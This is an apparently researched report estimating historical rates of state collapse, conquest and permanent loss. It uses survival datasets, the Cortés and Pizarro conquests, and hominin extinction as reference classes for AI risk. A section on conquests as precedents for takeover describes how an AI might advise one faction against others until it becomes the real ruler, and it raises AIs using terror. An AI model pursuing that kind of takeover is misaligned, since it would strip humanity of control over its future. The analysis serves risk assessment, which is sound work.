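Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, reached a similar result with 87 agrarian civilizations from a list by Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Harper treated them as if they had all begun in the same year and counted how many were left after each interval. The number fell by a steady 0.35% per year. (Harper's half-life of 82 years must be a slip, since this rate implies about 198.)

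In the largest study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found, by contrast, that the risk of termination rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off. They used survival analysis, the method that medical researchers use to see how the risk of death changes with age. Kemp, who worked on the study, reports in BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern appeared in two separate databases. One was MOROS ("Mortality of States"), with 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and the other was Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians curate, with 291 polities. The pattern also held when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession.

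Some independent evidence supports the idea that societies become more vulnerable as they age. Kemp says that the populations of the first farmers in Neolithic Europe and of the Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States recovered more and more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before their societies collapsed. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler, another member of the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside the society.

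Part of the disagreement may come from which states the databases leave out. Suppose every state faces the same risk every year and the mean life is 220 years, but historians list only states that lasted at least 50 years. A state that reaches 50 can expect another 220 years, so the mean on the list is 270. The risk on the list is zero for 50 years and then jumps to its true level, which looks like ageing. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) could have a weaker version of this problem. It includes only states whose institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma, which rules out some states that fell apart when their founder died. This could explain some of the low risk among young states, but it could hardly explain a rise that continues for two centuries.

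Another bias works in the opposite direction when a sample mixes fragile states with durable ones. The fragile states end early, so those that reach old age are mostly durable. This makes risk seem to fall with age, which could hide a real rise in each state's risk in the smaller studies. Whether states age in this way matters more for predicting what will happen to a particular old state than for estimating an average rate.

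*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) models an empire that expands until the costs of running it, which grow exponentially, outweigh the gains from expansion. The empire then loses territory. The researchers fitted this curve to 14 empires, including the Mongol Empire, the British Empire and Nazi Germany. We cannot use the model to estimate how often empires end, because all 14 had already risen and declined. It may also make decline look too smooth. Before fitting the curve, the researchers removed some of the most abrupt losses, such as the Mongol Empire's drop from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a single year, because they thought these reflected how the sources report dates. Ciliberti found that empires that lasted under three centuries typically ended close to their maximum size, and only longer-lived ones shrank noticeably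 first.

### The rate per century

If states last 220 years on average and their risk of ending stays constant over time, the chance that a state ends within a century is 1 − e^(−100/220), or about 37%. The other datasets give similar figures. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) gives the mean for the study by Scheffer and colleagues.

| Study | Cases | Mean life in years | Chance of ending per century at a constant rate | How risk changes with age |
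|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires | 220 | 37% | It doesn't |
| Harper | 87 civilizations | About 286 | 30% | It doesn't |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | 298 | 29% | It doesn't |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states and 291 polities | About 200 | 39% (lower for young states, higher for old ones) | It rises for two centuries, then levels off |

The upper limit on the natural extinction rate is between 0.1% and 0.7% per century, depending on the standard of evidence. States have ended at a rate of 37% per century, roughly 50 to 300 times that limit. The real gap is probably wider, because the rate for states is an average of observed cases, while the extinction figures are upper limits.

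States have kept falling while the species survived, but the 37% is a rate per state and the extinction bound applies to the whole species. If 20 empires existed at a time, with a mean life of 220 years, one would end about every 11 years, and most people might never hear of it. Comparing the two rates would give the odds of a worldwide collapse only if a state termination were a collapse and one state's fall brought down all the others.

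### What the databases count as an ending

State terminations often aren't collapses. A termination in MOROS may be a complete breakdown of political, economic and social institutions, but it may also be a coup by a warlord, a new Chinese dynasty, or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp says that separating collapses from changes of elite would make the dataset far more useful, and lists this as future work. In an interview carried by NZCity, he reportedly said that states can fade slowly or turn into something new, while only "a few simply collapse in on themselves".

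The rate of breakdown depends heavily on the share of terminations that were full breakdowns. If the share were one in ten, the rate would be one in 2,200 per year, or 4.4% per century, and the gap with extinction would narrow to a factor of between 6 and 40. One in ten is only an illustration, since nobody has published a share for these databases.

In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) compared 168 historical crises, which are unrelated to Ciliberti's 168 empires. Instead of dates, they recorded whether each crisis led to outcomes such as war, epidemics or constitutional reform. The outcomes varied widely and did not correlate with one another, so the fall of a government is a poor guide to how many people died, and a simple rule will probably be hard to find. In a summary for policymakers, *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, Hoyer, Francois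 and colleagues (2026) say that the vast majority of the crises ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse, and that a few societies came through with only mild damage.

Even the dates are open to dispute. Kemp asks in the BBC article whether the Byzantine Empire ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, in 1204, when crusaders sacked it and divided its territory, or in the seventh century, when it lost much of its land to the Islamic Caliphate. Scheffer and colleagues ran their analysis with both early and late dates to handle such cases. Arbesman lists Rome, at 400 years, and Byzantium, at 350, as separate empires. Ciliberti counts them as one empire that lasted more than a thousand years, yet counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Elam lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Kemp left it out of MOROS,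 along with 29 other polities whose dates or status as states were too uncertain.

Large states with written records dominate all of these lists. *Cliopatria*, a database of more than 1,600 polities (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), includes a polity only if written sources attest to it and, with rare exceptions, only if it covered at least 5,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years. MOROS excludes city-states. If historians have mostly missed small and short-lived states, the true termination rate is higher than the table shows. By the calculation above, a 50-year minimum would lower the apparent rate from 37% to 31% per century.

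Disputes over dates and missing states have a fairly small effect on estimates of how long states lasted. Four datasets with different rules all give an average of between 200 and 300 years, and Bennett and colleagues find that most of nearly 700 large polities lasted just a few centuries. There is more uncertainty about what happened to people when a state ended, and this could change the estimated rate of real collapse by a factor of ten or more.

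### Three famous collapses

A collapse can involve the end of a political order, a large loss of population, and a break in language, religion and ways of life. These don't always occur together, as the best-known cases show.

Historians usually date the political end of the western Roman Empire to 476 CE, when a general of barbarian origin deposed the last emperor in Italy. The eastern half carried on. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it covered 2.5 million square kilometres in 550, more than the western half had in 400. In the west, Germanic kings employed Roman officials and issued laws in Latin, the Church survived, and spoken Latin developed into French, Spanish and Italian. The losses were still severe in places. Rome's population fell from several hundred thousand in 400 to some tens of thousands by 550, and archaeologists find smaller buildings and less imported pottery across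 much of the west. Some poorer people may have gained, because wealth in the late western empire was very unequal. Kemp cites a calculation that put its wealth inequality at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum.

The Classic Maya were never a single state. During the eighth and ninth centuries CE, dozens of royal courts in the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, stopped putting up dated monuments, and most people left the cities over several generations. Archaeologists think the region lost most of its population. That loss was far worse than in most state terminations, but Maya culture continued. Cities further north, such as Chichén Itzá, grew, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. The Maya are among the 30 polities that Kemp excluded from MOROS, so the dataset's figures do not include this well-known collapse.

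Around 1200 BCE, several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. The Hittite empire in Anatolia broke up, and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned. Kemp follows the archaeologist Eric Cline in dating the collapse roughly to 1177 BCE, but says it took decades. Mycenaean Greece is one of the clearest examples of a full collapse, with a fall in population and lasting losses of government, writing and monumental building. Greeks kept speaking Greek but did not write again for about four centuries.

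These kingdoms had close ties through trade and diplomacy, so they are perhaps the best ancient example of failure spreading through a connected system. Egypt and Assyria survived, however. In the *Cliopatria* data, Egypt's territory shrank by about a tenth between 1200 and 1150 BCE, and Assyria's grew by about a sixth. These figures are rough because ancient borders are uncertain, and Bennett and colleagues warn that apparent stability may only reflect a lack of records.

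Some archaeologists think that "collapse" is the wrong word for most such cases. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argues that societies seldom vanish. Instead, people move, change how they govern themselves and keep much of their culture, and the book argues that talk of a lost civilization ignores their living descendants. Guy Middleton's *Understanding Collapse* (2017) similarly argues that states and ruling ideologies collapse, while civilizations generally do not. Whether an event is called a collapse can also depend on who wrote about it. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's later work, points out that historians have relied on records left by emperors, nobles and the literate, who had the most to lose.

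This is a good argument against treating every termination as a disaster, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because "transformation" seems too mild a word for what happened in the southern Maya lowlands or in Greece. Kemp takes a middle position in the BBC article, saying that many communities survived and even prospered during full-blown collapses. For estimating risk, it is best to record the political ending, the deaths and the cultural losses separately, so that nobody has to decide which of them counts as collapse.

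These three cases are also atypical. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues criticize research on crises for concentrating on a few famous examples, such as the fall of Rome, which can make severe outcomes seem more common than they were. Yet even the famous examples were regional. Taagepera observes that empires tend to collapse or shrink after anywhere from a few years to a few centuries near their maximum size, and that new empires with a different name, identity and centre then replace them.

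### From one region to the whole world

The risk of a worldwide collapse depends on how strongly state failures in different regions are linked. Suppose the world had ten regions, each with a 36.5% chance per century of losing its state (the unrounded figure from Arbesman's mean). If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten happening in the same century would be 0.365 to the power of 10, or about 4 in 100,000. If the regions always failed together, the chance would be 36.5%, nearly 9,000 times as high.

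The lower figure still overstates the chance that the whole world would be without working states at one time, because a region that fails early in a century can have a new state long before the century ends. If each region spent 20 years without a state after every failure, it would lack one for 20 years in every 240, or a twelfth of the time. If the regions failed independently, the chance that all ten lacked a state at a given moment would be one in 12 to the power of 10, or about one in 62 billion.

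In reality, regions are partly dependent on each other. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of a shock that topples all ten regions at once, and that they otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, because the independent failures add only a few thousandths of a percentage point. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often shared shocks happen. From the history of single states, we can say only that the chance is at most 37% per century, which is too wide a range to be useful.

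The history of the world as a whole gives a tighter limit, because, as Harper notes, the world-system has never collapsed. If all regions had always fallen together at Arbesman's rate, the chance of 5,000 years without a worldwide collapse would have been about one in seven billion, so they did not always fall together. The upper limit on the risk of worldwide collapse is therefore the 4.5% per century already calculated for a 5,000-year record.

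Much of that record has little bearing on the present. Before 1492, a war or a financial panic in Eurasia could not bring down a state in the Americas, so very few kinds of event could have caused a worldwide collapse. There are also fewer separate states than there were, so it would take fewer failures to bring them all down. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) calculates the "effective number" of polities, a count that gives more weight to the larger ones. With size measured by population, this number falls from about a thousand to 15 over 5,000 years.

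Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that this has left the world in more danger. The book examines how over 400 societies rose and fell during the past 5,000 years, according to *'Self-termination is most likely'*, Carrington's (2025) interview with Kemp. Kemp argues that elites who chase wealth and status make societies fragile, and that past collapses often left ordinary people better off. A farmer whose empire fell could stop paying taxes and keep farming. Kemp expects the next collapse to be far worse, because today's states form one interconnected system. Most people now depend on supply chains they could not replace, and rulers who fight to keep power may have nuclear weapons.

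In Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Kemp and colleagues also suggest that instability in a superpower such as the United States "could trigger a domino effect across borders". They cite Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as shocks that spread through international connections. Both reached nearly every country within months, but few, if any, states ended because of them, so a worldwide shock can fall well short of a worldwide collapse.

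A worldwide collapse would now do more harm than the fall of an ancient empire did, because so few people grow their own food. That part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear whether such a collapse has also become more likely. The old cases cannot settle that question, because none of those societies was part of a comparable global system.

There are several reasons to think modern societies are sturdier than ancient ones. A rich country can store food, buy it abroad and rebuild after a disaster, whereas a bad harvest could bring down an ancient kingdom. Knowledge is now much harder to lose. In Mycenaean Greece only a few palace scribes could write, so writing disappeared with the palaces. Today most adults can read, and copies of important technical works exist on every inhabited continent. The world also has many separate governments, farming regions and power grids,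 and those that escape a disaster can help those that don't.

Marten Scheffer, who led the study of ageing states, says in *Resource* that modern technology and international economic cooperation may help stabilise today's states, and that it is unclear whether they will follow the 200-year pattern. *Discover* suggests that societies have become more cohesive over time and quicker to recover from collapse, but that culture now changes faster, which could make them less stable. Scheffer also told the University of Exeter that "we cannot expect our modern societies to be immune" to what brought down earlier states. Perceived unfairness, and scarcity made worse by extreme weather, can still lead to violence.

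Historical evidence on what makes states last is limited and mixed. Bennett and colleagues find that states became dramatically larger after 500 BCE but did not last longer, so greater size and resources alone did not bring stability. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues report that Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the early twentieth escaped the usual results of a crisis. Both governments expanded their capacity to tax and administer, and wealthy elites accepted reforms such as wider voting rights and protection for workers. These cases suggest that a capable state can avert collapse if its leaders choose to use that capacity. In fourteenth-century Egypt, by contrast, the Mamluk rulers responded to floods and plague by spending heavily on monuments to themselves, and civil war followed. These few selected cases show that reform can work, but not how often it does.

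Both sides could be right, because the connections that help a region survive local shocks can also spread shocks from other regions. A country whose harvest fails can import grain, but if several major exporters fail at once, every importer suffers. Suppose that trade and technology have cut each region's risk of collapse per century from 37%, the figure for an ancient empire, to 5%, and that half of the remaining risk comes from shocks that hit all regions together. Although each region would be about seven times safer than an ancient empire, the chance of a worldwide collapse would be about 2.5% per century. That is hundreds of times the chance that ten ancient empires, failing independently, would all collapse in the same century.

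## Peoples and species that survived but lost control

Disempowerment is closer to conquest or colonial rule, where people go on living but somebody else makes the decisions, than to a coup. A general who overthrows a king can end a state without any outsider gaining power. Political scientists have counted the states that lost control to outsiders over the past two centuries, and historians have described a few cases in detail. Some writers on AI also consider species that *Homo sapiens* displaced or now has power over.

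### Counting state deaths

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first work to measure the rate of these losses systematically. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, a kingdom that lets an empire run its foreign affairs has died, even if it keeps its court and laws. Coups are excluded because the new rulers still conduct their own diplomacy.

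From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Fazal notes that there were only about a third as many states then as now. If there were about 65, each state's risk of dying was one in 195 per year, or about 40% per century. This is close to the 37% calculated from the lifespans of ancient empires, but the match is partly luck, because the ancient figure includes changes of dynasty, which Fazal leaves out, while Fazal's definition includes peaceful mergers.

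The risk was very uneven. States caught between two rivals were especially likely to die, as Poland did when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it between 1772 and 1795. Trade agreements offered little protection. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with Britain or France died more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern states where those powers kept embassies and consulates. Many Indian leaders took Britain's treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab as recognition of their statehood, but Britain never opened diplomatic missions there. Fazal says this kind of slight often came before an invasion.

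All such figures depend on what counts as a state. The widely cited Correlates of War register lists just 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Its main test is whether both Britain and France had sent a diplomat ranked chargé d'affaires or higher. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths found about 219 states for the same year, according to *Before Colonization*, a review of their 2025 book in Asian Review of Books. Their *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (2020) requires only a population of 10,000, autonomy, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant powers, and it lists 482 states between 1816 and 2016.

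The nineteenth century looks far worse on this wider count. Griffiths (2025) says in *Colonization* that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that hundreds of them had largely disappeared by the start of the twentieth century because of European colonialism. Griffiths thinks this may be "the largest state extinction event in history".

The codebook lists 120 entries that were missing from the first version of the dataset, among them Benin, Fiji and Lübeck. All of them had ended by 1944, and 118 had ended by the end of 1911. Long-lived states such as Japan, Siam and Ethiopia were already on the older lists, so the death rate for all states was below 100%. Some states ended without being conquered, including ten small German states that ended in August 1866, when they allied with Prussia on the way to German unification.

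State death has become rare since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Fazal also counts some occupations that left borders in place, such as those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal attributes most of the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced. Nuclear weapons also made great powers more wary of war, and trade gave them access to resources they might once have seized.

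Other researchers doubt that the change was so complete. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, studies a wider group of political units. These include "territorial contenders", which control land without foreign recognition, as Somaliland does, according to a note on the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. One chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), finds that in the developing world, the only region it covers, contenders became less likely to die after 1945, but sovereign states did not. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to seize parts of states, unlike attempts to seize whole ones, remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. The norm may also be weakening. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be tempted into wars of conquest if Russia is allowed to keep Ukrainian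 territory.

Fazal's definition also misses much of what matters for disempowerment. In 1956, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and installed a friendlier government. Hungary remained a separate country, so this was not a conquest in Fazal's sense, but Hungarians had lost much of their say over their future. Part of the decline in conquest since 1945 may reflect a shift from annexing countries to controlling them indirectly.

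### Cortés in Mexico

Writers on AI cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico most often. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, gives a short account of it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He worked at first from Wikipedia and later read three history books on the subject.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, though Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Mexica, or Aztecs, ruled several million people from Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma II hostage in the palace, and governed through him.

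The expedition then nearly failed. The Spanish authorities in Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Soon after he returned to Tenochtitlán in the summer of 1520, its people drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them.

The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city-state and longtime enemy of the Mexica, where Cortés gathered a coalition. Many cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlán, and others tried to stay out of the war. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Smallpox had killed people on both sides, including thousands in the capital. Macmillan's *Spaniards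 Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the city's fall as much to the epidemic as to Spanish arms and strategy.

Cortés then claimed the whole region as New Spain and asserted Spanish authority over the peoples who had fought beside him, breaking his treaties with them. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one participant points out that the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages. They worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and more direct rule came only much later. The Tlaxcalans did better than most. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* says they won exemptions from tribute, kept their own names and had the right to bear arms.

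The same essay compares the British conquests of New Zealand and Australia. Many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown in 1840. They gave up much more sovereignty under the English text than under the Māori text, and Māori went on to lose most of their land, but they kept some legal standing as a people. Britain treated Australia as *terra nullius*, nobody's land, and Aboriginal Australians had even less protection. The essay suggests that Māori did better because they had adopted firearms, built strong fortifications and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate. It is a layperson's account, based partly on a novel and on conversations with AI models, so its explanations are less reliable than the basic contrast between the two countries. That contrast shows that disempowerment comes in degrees, which a count of state deaths doesn't measure.

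### Conquests as precedents for AI takeover

Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not necessarily need godlike technology, or more power than everyone else combined, to take over the world. Cortés had neither when he conquered the Aztec empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro set out with 168 soldiers to conquer the Inca empire, which was larger than the Aztec one. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, from states that sometimes had more cannon than he did.

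Kokotajlo thinks these men had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. It seems unlikely that they would have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. The Spaniards had already taken the Canary Islands, for example, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

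The talk describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A newcomer wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next, so a force that starts out tiny never has to face the whole empire at once. An AI might do something similar by advising one group in its conflicts with others, until the AI became the real ruler.

Critics of the essay mainly objected that it underrated disease. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading the three histories. Albuquerque's success is the best evidence for dropping it, since he had no help from plague or civil war. But he took ports rather than whole empires, so his campaign is a weaker precedent for total takeover.

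The dispute over the American cases is about how much an epidemic weakens a state. If an empire starts 10,000 times as strong as its invaders and an epidemic cuts its strength by 90%, it is still 1,000 times as strong, and its conquest remains surprising. But a state that has lost its ruler, its commanders and most of its workers may be unable to organise any defence, so its strength could fall by much more than 90%. Nobody has settled the question by comparing invaded and uninvaded states that suffered such losses.

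Cortés's thousand Spaniards defeated the Aztec empire alongside a large coalition of its native enemies, and ended up in charge of that coalition. This makes the military result less astonishing, but it hardly weakens the warning about AI. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join a war against an old enemy, and by winning it they helped set up a power that would later rule them.

The argument shows at most that a takeover by an initially weak party is possible. To estimate how likely one is, we would also need to know how often similar attempts failed.

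### Other hominins and the great apes

When one people conquered another, both were human. Humans' relations with other species are the only cases in which one kind of intelligent being gained power over another, and those relations ended in two ways.

About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, all of which are now extinct. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Researchers disagree about the cause. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and territory, but Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups and faced sharp swings in climate. Some interbred with modern humans, and most people alive today carry a little of their DNA. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list local competition between species among the ordinary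 causes of extinction, so modern humans could have driven Neanderthals extinct without intending to.

Chimpanzees and gorillas survive, but people decide how much forest they keep and whether anyone may hunt them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which maintains the main global list of threatened species, classes every species of great ape except our own as endangered or critically endangered. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because governments and charities paid for rangers and vets. The gorillas had no part in that decision, and people could reverse it.

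The Neanderthals are therefore a precedent for extinction and the apes for disempowerment. One possible reason for the difference is that Neanderthals hunted the same animals and wanted the same land as modern humans, while apes lived mostly in forests that people had little use for until recently. If so, the outcome with AI would depend on how far its use of land, energy and materials conflicted with ours. The difference could also be one of timing, since ape populations have mostly been shrinking and apes could still die out while depending on human goodwill.

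Both comparisons are limited in an important way, because people design AI systems, choose their values and test them before release, though imperfectly. Gorillas did none of this with humans. People therefore have chances that no other species had to prevent a bad outcome.

### Choosing the reference class

There are four serious objections to using these cases as a guide to AI. The most obvious is that the conquerors were human, and an AI might lack their reasons for keeping people alive. The conquerors of Mexico needed local people to grow food, mine silver and fight. Some conquerors also had scruples. By the time Britain annexed New Zealand, a humanitarian movement in Britain was embarrassed by what had happened in Australia.

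*Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* notes that Cortés relied heavily on terror to win cooperation, and suggests that AIs might use torture if they needed human help. An AI that could easily overpower everyone would not need that help, so it would lack both this reason for cruelty and Cortés's reason for sparing people. The Mexica also had no influence over Cortés's character before he arrived, whereas developers can try to shape an AI's. These differences are a good reason to distrust the analogy, but they don't settle whether it makes AI look too dangerous or too safe.

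The famous conquests are also famous because they succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. Kokotajlo first thought of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted there would be a third, and found Albuquerque by searching. That is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquerors will not find those who failed.

Asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to 12 parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. If those count as attempts, two of eight to 14 expeditions succeeded, or 14% to 25%. If only expeditions that reached a major empire count, there were two and both succeeded, on Kokotajlo's account. Fazal's data do not have this problem, because they cover states that survived as well as states that died.

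The rate of lost control can be almost anything, depending on what counts as a unit. A Balinese kingdom of a few tens of thousands counts as one state, and so does China. When Butcher and Griffiths lowered their minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000 and improved their research, the total rose from 363 states to 482. Peoples without a state may not be counted at all. The 120 added entries include four Māori groups but no Aboriginal Australian ones, although Aboriginal people lost at least as much.

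| What the researcher counts | What happened | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| States on a narrow list, 1816–1945 | One death every three years among about 65 states | About 40% per century |
| All states with at least 10,000 people, from 1820 to the First World War | A fall from about 219 to perhaps 65 | About 70% in a century |
| Centuries since 1500 in which outsiders conquered at least one state | All of them | 100% |
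| Humanity as a whole | No case | None observed |

The 70% figure is rough. It relies on the finding that the wide and narrow counts converge around the First World War, and it assumes that both were then about 65. It is also a net figure, so it leaves out states that appeared and disappeared in between.

The hardest objection, based on the last row of the table, is that humanity as a whole has never lost control to anything. Every conquest in the data moved power from one group of humans to another. No empire has ever ruled the world, and a rate based on local conquests doesn't account for whatever prevented that. Kokotajlo agrees that empires become harder to hold together as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive and people at the edges share fewer loyalties with the centre. Another participant in the discussion notes that the Mongol empire, the largest of premodern times by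 population, split in a war of succession within about a generation.

This is a strong reason not to treat 40% or 70% per century as the chance of losing control to AI, but a weaker reason to be confident that the chance is low, because the exposure time is close to zero. The ancestors of gorillas also went millions of years without losing control to another species, but gorillas lost it once humans appeared. AI systems might also escape some of the limits on human empires, since they can communicate instantly across the world and don't die and leave succession disputes.

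### What people would lose

Another difficulty with calling any of this a loss of control is that most people in history had very little control to lose. They could not vote, and rulers they had never met decided whether they would go to war. The Aztecs had already conquered some of the peoples the Spaniards later conquered, so under Spanish rule farmers there paid tribute to a different distant capital.

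People often had more control at the local level. Griffiths finds that most non-Western states of the nineteenth century ruled through vassals and left local leaders a high degree of autonomy. Villages and towns often settled matters that a modern government would decide. So conquest could take away much of people's practical self-rule even if they had never had a say in who ruled the state. In Mexico, people lost their local self-rule more slowly than they lost the empire.

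Control can mean three things. A person can have a say over the government, as most adults in a democracy do. A people can govern itself, even if only a king and a few nobles make the decisions. And humans in general can determine what happens to humanity, even if no single person or people does. Medieval peasants had no say over their government, though their people may have had some self-rule. Tlaxcala lost much of its self-rule when Spain took charge. In both cases, humans still determined what happened to humanity, because their rulers were human too.

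An AI takeover would remove the third kind, and probably the other two with it. People's choices have shaped history, even though nobody has ever steered humanity as a whole and the result was mostly unplanned. Even tyrants needed soldiers to obey them and farmers to feed the soldiers, so they could not ignore everyone's wishes forever, and some of their subjects' descendants eventually won the vote. Rulers who needed nothing from people would not face that pressure. People would then lose both the control they had at the time and any self-government they might have gained later.

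## When a loss becomes permanent

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and most of the losses in the historical record were not. New empires replaced old ones, and Greeks began writing again after about four centuries without writing. Poland disappeared as a state in 1795 and returned in 1918. But the record is too short to show that losses are rarely permanent.

### What a short record can show

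By 1900, Poland had been off the map for 105 years. It returned in 1918, but the map of 1900 would have looked the same if it never had. A loss still in force may end next year or never, and waiting can prove that it was temporary but not that it is permanent. Historians can therefore list hundreds of temporary losses and no proven permanent ones, whatever proportion of losses are actually permanent.

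The formula for the extinction bound applies here too. Let r be the chance per year that a loss ends. The probability that the loss lasts at least t years is e^(−rt), compared with 1 for a permanent loss. Setting the ratio of the two at 0.1 gives r = ln(10)/t. For a loss that has lasted 100 years, r is 2.3% per year, which means an average wait of 43 years. A loss that has lasted a century is therefore good evidence against much faster recovery, but only weak evidence against slower recovery. If such losses lasted 200 years on average, 61% would still be in force after a century.

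We can judge some losses permanent without waiting, such as the extinction of the Neanderthals, because we know what recovery would take. But whether human extinction is a permanent loss depends on whose future we mean. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and another intelligent species might take our place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* puts the chance of this above 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived, because Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

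A claim that a collapse or a loss of control would be permanent needs the same kind of support. We have to ask what could end it and whether anything would prevent that. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that people could be permanently disempowered even if their civilization was able to recover.

### Rebuilding after a collapse

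In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez wrote a second study on whether the survivors of a worldwide collapse would rebuild, which she later published as a rough draft. She starts from a very bad case, in which the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. To rebuild, they would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, all within about 5,000 years of one another. The leading explanation is that crops needed the stable, mild climate that followed the last ice age, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that farming is not hard to invent once the climate allows it, and expects that it would return within years if it were lost.

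Industry is harder to judge because it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That might mean it needs very rare conditions. But British methods spread so quickly that no other society had time to industrialise independently, so we would expect only one case even if industrial revolutions came easily.

Some historians think earlier societies came close to industrializing. The Roman Empire had growing coal production, long-distance trade and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery. Others argue that Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Rodriguez adopts this less hopeful view to be cautious.

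Her best guess is that industry would take 10,000 years to follow farming if history were rerun. For her pessimistic estimate of 90,000 years, she assumes that only one in ten reruns would have an industrial revolution as early as ours.

She then estimates how much faster survivors could do it with what we leave behind. The state of natural resources, together with leftover buildings and machines, multiplies the speed by 0.5 to 1.5. Surviving knowledge multiplies it by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and values by 5 to 10. A possible aversion to technology multiplies it by 0.9 at worst. Multiplied together, these factors give a speed-up of 2.7 to 90 times. Dividing 10,000 years by those two numbers gives her best-guess range of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

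The factor for institutions affects the estimates most, and Rodriguez calls it "very speculative". Without it, the full range would run from about 1,100 to 165,000 years. Each end of the ranges is an average wait, so the ranges understate how much the actual wait could vary. She assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so an average of 33,000 years implies a 1 in 20 chance of waiting more than 99,000 years.

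Her view that knowledge would survive has better support. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Fuel may not be a serious obstacle the first time either. A single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850.

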